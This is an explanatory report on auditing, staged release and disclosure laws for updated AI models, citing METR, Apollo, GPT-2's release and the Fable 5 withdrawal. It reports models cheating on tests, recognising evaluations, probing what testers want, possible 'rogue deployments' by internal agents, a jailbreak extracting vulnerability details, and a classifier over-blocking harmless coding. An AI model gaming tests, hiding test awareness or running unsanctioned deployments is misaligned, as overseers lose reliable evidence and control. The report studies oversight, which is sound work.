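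The weights are written down, but the probabilities they multiply come from a trained model. Suppose the model predicts a 0.1% chance that someone will tap "not interested" on a post. That prediction lowers the post's score by 0.043 points with the August weight and 0.056 with the December weight. If X then retrained the model and the prediction doubled to 0.2%, the deduction would rise to 0.111. The retraining would affect the score more than four months of changes to the weight, without any change to the ranking code.

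Readers also have to trust that X is running the code it published. Mick could not tell whether a new penalty for posts that fish for replies was active, because the last switch controlling it was not public. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk said in July that X would invite outside reviewers to check that the live system matches the published code. Model providers still lack a comparable way to show that the version reviewed is the version running.

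## Outside testers and auditors inside the companies

Readers of X's ranking code have to trust that X is running it, just as readers of a system card have to trust the developer's test results. Companies can let selected outsiders check these claims. They may give testers a model before its release, switch off its safeguards, share internal documents or make staff available for interviews, usually under a confidentiality agreement.

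*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed outside testing and auditing as of December 2025. Most testers had the same access as any customer. A few had more access under private contracts, and developers could influence when they tested, what they covered and what they published. Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that test or certify AI systems, so they know the field well but would also benefit if companies bought more audits.

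### Testing a product and auditing a company

A product test examines how one model or system behaves. An audit of a company's processes checks whether the company does what it claims, such as running the tests its policy requires and releasing the version it tested.

Product testers could have caught the flattery in the GPT-4o update if they had received the new version early and thought to look for it. An auditor who had read OpenAI's release procedure months before could have noticed that none of the release tests measured sycophancy, but could not have said how much any particular version flattered people.

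Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company, because a sound test of one product can give a false impression. A developer may also have research models that only its staff use, versions made for particular customers, and internal tools with more permissions than the public product. Readers could learn little about any of these from a favourable report on the main chatbot. The report could also become outdated if the company relaxed one of the chatbot's filters or connected it to a new tool.

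### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that what auditors can find depends heavily on the access they have. Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access and gives auditors some internal information, such as the probabilities of candidate words. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer made and deployed the model, including training data, code and internal test results.

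Critics of relying on black-box access argue that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter. Auditors also can't tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. And a developer that knows the test questions can train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. White-box auditors can use the model's internal calculations to search for harmful prompts more efficiently. They can also fine-tune the model to see whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. They can run these tests on the developer's computers, without receiving a copy of the weights.

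*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives more weight to black-box testing than Casper and colleagues do, treating it as the minimum for any informative audit. Such tests work on any kind of model and show how the system behaves, whereas training documentation shows only how it was made. AuditBench gives this view some support, while the hidden-objective auditing game supports Casper and colleagues.

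Outside-the-box access may be as useful as access to the weights for reviewing an update. For example, an auditor who learns that a developer has added a reward based on users' ratings has a good reason to test whether the model flatters users.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits can differ so much in depth that the word "audited" means little on its own. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support. They stress that the costs are very uncertain.

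| Level | Duration | Main access | What auditors could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, with and without safety filters; some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of test logs, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
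| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and their weights, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies and consider the two highest levels not yet feasible.

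The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is especially important for systems that change often. At AAL-1, auditors mostly rely on what the company tells them it has deployed, while at AAL-2 they check that the model they examined is the one customers receive, for example by comparing statistical signatures of the two. Regular checks of this kind could supply much of the missing chain of custody without requiring the company to publish anything secret.

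### What outside testers have found

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government institutes that test AI models. Brundage and colleagues report that the institutes' pre-release tests have found safety problems that developers fixed before launch. In September 2025, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. In 2026, Microsoft signed testing agreements with both institutes, and Google DeepMind and xAI signed with CAISI, according to the newsletter Superintelligence.

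Private groups do similar work. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June. OpenAI provided the final version, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. METR usually reports a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the estimate for this model was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR doesn't consider its test reliable at the higher figure. The test did show that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, but it didn't produce a single trustworthy estimate of the time horizon.

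Outsiders can also review a company's reasoning. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but was persuaded by later evidence, including its own tests.

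METR published its review of the original report and a second review that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make, so readers can see which criticisms came before the revisions. If METR had published only the second review, Anthropic's original report would have looked better than it was.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. This finding depends on both the models and the safeguards around them, so METR could not have reached it by testing a public chatbot.

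In October 2026, METR reported that outside reviewers had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents. The same month, OpenAI described wider monitoring coverage in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*.

### How long they had and who approved the results

Testers often have little time before a launch. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. METR's review of OpenAI's monitoring took three weeks, and its study of the four companies covered a month. Testers may be able to run prepared tests in a few weeks, but they have little time left to follow up on a strange result.

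The company being tested may also control what the tester publishes. METR disclosed that it needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish its post about GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. Readers can't know whether OpenAI asked for changes.

METR negotiated better terms for its report on the four companies. The companies could decide which of their secrets METR disclosed, but they had no right to approve the report as a whole. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information, so readers can't tell from the four names in the report whether another company took part and left.

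METR is unusually open about how this arrangement affected its judgement. It depends on good relations with the companies, and says this made it slower to object to redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, which a customer choosing between two developers would have wanted. METR still stands by its conclusions.

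Payment can create similar pressure. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud its auditors failed to stop, as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients. They would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose any shares they hold. They also want alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors. Even an auditor with guaranteed fees may worry about losing access after a critical report.

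### Why an update dates an audit

An audit of a model's behaviour applies only to the version tested. Further training leaves no readable record of what changed, and training aimed at one behaviour can also change others, so the auditor can't assume that any particular finding still holds until someone reruns the relevant tests.

Brundage and colleagues found that assessments were one-off and that developers frequently updated systems without giving outsiders access to reassess them. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI published a document in August on updates to GPT-5.6. METR's June measurements may still be roughly right for a later version, but they can't establish that.

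Some findings last longer than others. METR's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 also covered any less capable Anthropic model, so it would still apply to a slightly weaker version. A small amount of training could raise or lower how often a model flatters people, so a finding about that rate could go out of date sooner.

Even repeated audits can fall behind, because a careful review can easily take longer than the gap between releases. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times, but its reviews of the August 2026 report appeared on 20 October and 5 November. By then, METR had already published a summary of its pre-release test of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

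If a provider made 40 updates a year and wanted an AAL-1 audit of each, at $300,000 and three weeks per audit, the audits would cost $12 million and take 120 weeks of work, enough to require at least three teams. A large developer could afford that, but qualified auditors might be harder to find, especially if its competitors did the same. Small updates would also get as much attention as large ones.

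Brundage and colleagues suggest checking systems more often the faster they change. Auditors might examine a company's governance once or twice a year and review major releases and incidents as they happen, while automated tests run continuously on the live service. Each audit certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would lapse or drop to a lower level if those conditions changed materially. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger this. Automated tests would be cheap to repeat, but auditors would have to keep the test questions out of the developer's training data.

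Auditors can also examine the update process, which usually changes more slowly than the model. They could pick a sample of past updates and check whether the company tested the final version each time, whether anyone objected, and who overruled the objection. They could also compare the internal record with the public change log to look for unannounced updates. This would give customers some reason to trust updates that no outsider has tested.

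A company can faithfully follow a poor process. OpenAI ran its usual tests on the GPT-4o update, so an auditor who checked only that the tests were run would have approved it. Process auditors therefore have to ask whether the tests are good enough and need to try some of the resulting models. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about leaving too much of this checking to the manufacturer.

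### Models that recognise tests

Repeated tests are less informative if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Some models' reasoning includes remarks that a situation looks like a test, and testers can count these remarks. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the testing group Apollo Research received an early version on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, before the model's release on 5 February. Apollo saw no serious misalignment in its preliminary tests, but the model's output referred to being tested so often that Apollo decided it could learn little without much longer experiments and gave no formal assessment.

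Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo found the opposite pattern in GPT-5.6 Sol, which mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5. The count alone doesn't show whether the newer model was worse at recognising tests or recognised them without saying so.

In one of Apollo's tests for deliberate underperformance, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work out what the testers wanted. The news site Forkast reports that in about 70% of the samples where it did this, it was completely wrong about what they were measuring. A model that misjudges a test may fail to game it, but its answers still don't show what it would do in ordinary use.

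A model's ability to recognise tests is a particular problem when reviewers compare an old version with a new one. If the rate of bad behaviour falls after an update, the new model may behave better or may only be better at spotting tests. Auditors can make the tests more like real conversations, and those with white-box access can look for signs that the model recognises a test without saying so. They can also study logs of real use, if privacy rules allow it.

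OpenAI reported cheating and concealment in GPT-5.6. METR saw the company's detection and disclosure of this behaviour as a good sign that it could catch something worse. That is reasonable evidence about the faults OpenAI found, but the report would not include behaviour that a model had successfully hidden.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should have internal controls that monitor their models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent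 board committee that receives the reports.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The auditors report to the board committee, and the four commitments Mascellino lists do not include publishing the auditors' findings.

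The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical controls |
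| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Companies have also promised only to "aim" for the board meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

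The auditor's job is also unclear. Under the September text, an auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, which is an audit of its processes. Under the December statement, companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could mean testing each model as it changes. Customers would learn different things from these two kinds of audit, and a company could choose the easier one.

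Auditors have complained that the accord sets no rules for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore claim to have met the same commitment after audits of very different quality. A firm might even assess controls it had helped to design. Another auditor, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), argues for rules on the grounds that a credible market would protect the public and stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

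Both writers sell audits. Desai's firm, Schellman, offers accredited AI assessments, and a rule requiring accreditation could bring it customers and keep out cheaper competitors. The objection is still sound, and Brundage and colleagues had called for accreditation, and for a public body to oversee AI auditors, months before the accord existed. The United States set up such a body for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. However, smaller research groups, which have done much of the most useful testing so far, might struggle to meet strict entry rules.

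The government's scrutiny is not very open either. A voluntary framework lets it see some models before release but gives it no power to block them, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In September, advocacy groups asked the White House to publish that framework (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)).

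### New York City's hiring-algorithm audits

New York City has gone further than the accord by requiring companies to publish audit results. Since July 2023, employers there may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results on their websites. The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, for example, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75.

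Few employers have posted an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for job applicants.

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and the law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or substantially assists it. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law, which is why Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". An employer may also see a legal risk in publishing a poor result.

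A New York State Comptroller audit of the city's enforcement, published in December 2025, suggests that many violations of the law had gone unnoticed. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints, but when the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, staff misdirected three-quarters of them.

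Even an employer that complies fully may be posting an old result. The law limits an audit's age to one year but doesn't limit how much the tool can change in that time, so a vendor could retrain its tool the day after the audit and employers could keep using the posted figures for months. The AI accord has neither New York's legal penalties nor its requirement to publish.

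## Evidence from staged release

Evidence from a staged release comes from people using the system, rather than from auditors examining it. The release reveals a fault only if early users run into it and someone notices.

### What a stage needs

The time between stages lets the developer observe the system and fix problems, and gives other people time to prepare. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes OpenAI's first staged release as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

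Waiting produces little evidence by itself. The developer also needs a measure of what it is worried about, a threshold at which it will stop, and a practical way to stop. The small trial that preceded the GPT-4o rollback used the wrong measure, since users gave flattering responses higher ratings.

A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later. Someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which adds that serious research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or even years.

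### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write realistic paragraphs, but held back the full version because it feared that people would use it for spam and fake news. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that OpenAI then published four sizes of the model over nine months, using the time between releases to study risks and benefits. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reported that the largest came out on 5 November.

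| Number of weights | Published | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February 2019 | – |
| 355 million | May 2019 | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August 2019 | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November 2019 | 6.91 |

The scores come from a survey by researchers at Cornell University, one of OpenAI's four partners. The Middlebury Institute studied whether terrorists could use GPT-2, the University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could recognise the model's text. In August, OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-weight model, could change its plan to publish the largest model.

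The findings were mixed. The Middlebury team showed that people could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, although the company had said in August that a working detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. But the largest model's text was only slightly more credible than the previous model's. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and published the model.

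OpenAI had several measures, but it had not said how bad a result would have to be to stop the release. People could have cited the detector as a reason to wait or the credibility scores as a reason to go ahead. Other groups had released larger models by November, but OpenAI said it had kept to its plan partly to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

The absence of known misuse is hard to interpret. GPT-2 may have been too weak to interest propagandists, or the delay may have given people time to prepare. Misuse may also have gone unseen, because people who download weights can run them in private. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. GPT-2 was released only in stages, so there is no immediate full release of the same model to compare it with.

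Critics had objected from the start. The digital rights group EFF complained that OpenAI had published a list of general risks instead of a rigorous assessment, had shown the full model to a few journalists but not to academics who could have studied those risks, and had set no date for a full release. The later partnerships answered part of this complaint, though OpenAI still chose the partners.

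In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Hugh Zhang argued that the caution was misplaced. Secrecy may be necessary for technologies that destroy things, Zhang wrote, but the best defence against technologies that deceive people is to make everyone aware of them. Zhang's example was Photoshop, which did little lasting damage because people learned to distrust photographs. Zhang also found none of OpenAI's sample texts good enough to misuse, and suggested that if OpenAI insisted on a delay, it should commit to a release date.

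Others could also build the model themselves. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) estimated that training a copy in a month would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model. The delay lasted for a while because other developers chose to respect it. None of these groups had published a full-size copy by then, and some had adopted staged releases of their own.

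MIT Technology Review reported that Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for AI was one of those developers, applauded the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, later wrote that people who forecast AI risks have a poor record of predicting when the harms will arrive and how severe they will be. Willison (2024) quotes Clark's essay and adds that by then anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for around $20.

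### Mythos and the June executive order

In 2026 developers staged their releases mainly by choosing who could use a model. On 7 April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to the partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing software flaws. Willison (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic restricted access to give the software industry time to prepare.

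This delay had a more definite purpose than GPT-2's, because the partners could use the model to find and fix specific flaws before attackers had anything as good. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling. The public could not test any of what the card said about Mythos.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that gave the government a role in these early stages. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "other trusted partners", and may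 work with the government to choose those partners. A May draft allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The 30 days come before the partners' stage, so the public may wait much longer. The scheme is voluntary, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing. It does not mention updates to a model the government has already examined, so a developer can't tell from the order alone whether retraining should lead to another review.

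### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos went to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

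The government's letter gave no details of its concern, and officials offered only verbal evidence, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller explanation on 30 June. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and prompted it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic repeated the exercise with other models and found that every one it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

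Anthropic then trained a new safety classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, though Anthropic gave no figure. When Fable blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to an older model. Mythos returned first, on 26 June, to more than 100 American companies and agencies, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counts 18 days without the models.

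The public learned most of this from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the flaw was minor. The administration said it feared that hostile users could bypass the safeguards, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Neither statement helps an outsider judge how dangerous the flaw was. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong, but CAISI's own results would be better evidence.

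The episode showed that a hosted model can be stopped quickly, but there was no agreed threshold for doing so. US and UK government testers had contributed to thousands of hours of testing of Fable's safeguards before launch, yet the government recalled the model three days after release. Anthropic said afterwards that the industry had no common way to rate jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. It proposed scoring each one on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's account is right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure.

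### GPT-5.6 and the argument about licensing

Later in June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had planned an open launch, but on 26 June it began a preview for a small group whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

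People disagree about who now makes these decisions. Two sources told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could have early access, while a White House official said that timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies" (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a licensing system. In the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that no single step created a licence, but that together the steps let the government set the standards, choose the early users and decide when the public gets a model. After what happened to Anthropic, a company that receives a "request" has good reason to treat it as an order. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026)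 had reached much the same conclusion in June. The government finished its voluntary framework in early August but had not published it by October, when Conner (2026) wrote in Lawfare, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI …*, that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

The legal case against calling it licensing is that the order disclaims licensing and that, according to the law and policy journal Just Security, courts would quickly block a mandatory system without authority from Congress. But export controls already had legal force, and the administration used them. Conner's argument depends on an inference about why OpenAI complied. The timing makes that inference reasonable, though OpenAI described its decision as the best route to a wider release.

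Unlike a normal licensing system, this one does not tell applicants what they have to prove. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called it "opaque, almost vibes-based", PYMNTS reports. Conner and Anthropic both accept that the government may sometimes need to block a model, but they want a process set out in law. One bill in Congress would require approval before release. Clark warned in 2024 that governments rarely give up such powers once they have them.

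### Utah's prescribing pilots

Medical regulators in Utah have staged releases more explicitly. In one pilot, the company Legion uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires doctors to review the first 250 requests before they reach the pharmacy, and the doctors' agreement rate with the AI must exceed 98%, which allows at most four disagreements. Doctors review the next 1,000 requests after they reach the pharmacy, and the agreement rate must exceed 99%. A similar pilot run by Doctronic also has stages of 250 and 1,000 patients, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

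A hypothetical pilot with rounder numbers illustrates how much evidence such stages provide. An AI issues new prescriptions, and a doctor approves each one for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

Suppose each patient receives one prescription and the doctors find no serious errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing *n* cases without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

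(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 100 clean cases, the upper bound on the rate of serious errors is 3%, and after 500 it is 0.6%. A rate of 0.6% would still mean 60 serious errors among 10,000 patients. To lower the bound to 0.1%, doctors would need to check about 3,000 cases without finding an error.

The calculation assumes that doctors recognise every serious error, that later patients resemble the earlier ones, and that the system stays the same. A trained update breaks the last assumption. If the company retrained its model after the 400th patient, it would at first have no cases from which to calculate a bound for the new version. By the 500th patient it would have 100 cases, and the bound would be 3% again.

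The company could still use the earlier record by running the 400 saved cases through the new model and asking doctors to review every decision that changed. This would catch many faults with little effort, but only for the kinds of patient already included in the pilot. The regulator could also limit the AI to a short list of low-risk treatments. If ordinary code enforced that list, retraining couldn't extend it, so the harm from the worst possible prescription would stay fairly mild.

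The regulator would have to decide whether the company must restart the stages after an update. Without that requirement, an updated model could go straight to weekly checks. With a sample of 20 cases a week, doctors would need five weeks to get back to a bound of 3% and 25 weeks to reach 0.6%. Restarting after every change would be safer but could leave a small company permanently in the first stage and might discourage it from fixing known faults. A sensible compromise would be to rerun old cases after every update and restart the stages if more than a set number of decisions changed.

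### Delay, early users and published weights

Delay is the most visible drawback of staging. Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5 when the company had to withdraw it. Staging is also less useful if a rival soon releases a similar model. On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which largely matched Fable and GPT-5.6. David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, responded that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules". But GPT-5.6's restricted preview lasted less than two weeks before the government approved a wider launch, so the preview can explain very little of the narrowing gap.

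Early access is also valuable, so whoever chooses the early users can do favours. Conner imagines a government giving one political party a new model before an election and refusing it to the other. A company can also favour its largest customers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed that a neutral board should choose the early users, partly so that testers would not fear losing access if they published unflattering results. A board could also choose a more varied group, since security engineers looking for software flaws are unlikely to discover that a model flatters lonely people or gives bad medical advice.

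A developer can't take back weights once it has published them. OpenAI limited this risk with GPT-2 by releasing the smallest model first, so it learned something from each release before publishing a larger model. But published weights also let outsiders keep an old version and compare it with a new one. Anthropic controlled the whole Fable 5 system, so it could withdraw the model and bring it back with a different classifier. For the same reason, its customers could not run the June version beside the July one to see which harmless requests the system had started to refuse.

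## Laws that say which changes must be disclosed

A law that makes companies report changes needs a way to decide which changes are big enough to report. California and New York mostly leave that decision to the developer. In the EU, the decision can depend on whether the provider planned the change in advance, how much computing power the change took, or whether it made the model riskier. US medical regulators can approve a set of future changes together with the original product.

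### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in this total, so a developer can't avoid the law by moving most of the training into later stages. The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

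Under the act, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders took part in them. The act counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage through one of a few kinds of event, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping human control. A system card that contains all the required information counts as the report.

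The act does not define "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough to require disclosures" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only to the act's definitions of a frontier model and the two classes of developer.

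This approach is defensible because developers know their training methods better than legislators do, and a number written into law could soon be out of date. A clear test in the framework would also be enforceable, since a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on 28 May as its framework under SB 53, has no explicit test for when a model counts as substantially modified. In the closest passage, OpenAI says it may run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model, partly to decide whether its report needs updating. Another passage lists reasons for updating a report, but only for models subject to EU law. OpenAI could argue that these passages are enough, because the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures, according to the California Assembly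 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

SB 53 is more precise about changes to the framework itself. A large developer that makes a material change to it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This lets readers see when a company changes its promises, but it doesn't stop the company from weakening them. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

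The public learns much less about models that a company uses only internally. The act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so staff can work with a retrained model for months before any public report is due. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that legislators removed internal models from the public disclosure duties to meet opponents' concerns. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million.

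### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original act did not require a transparency report. The amendment added that requirement for new or substantially modified frontier models, following California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Developers' frameworks must also cover when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A developer could therefore use the same test in both states, even if its wording is vague.

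The two states differ more on when incidents must be reported. California gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A memo from New York's governor, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), describes a limit of 72 hours from when the developer determines that such an incident has occurred. A company that investigated for three weeks before making that determination could therefore report later under New York's rule than under California's.

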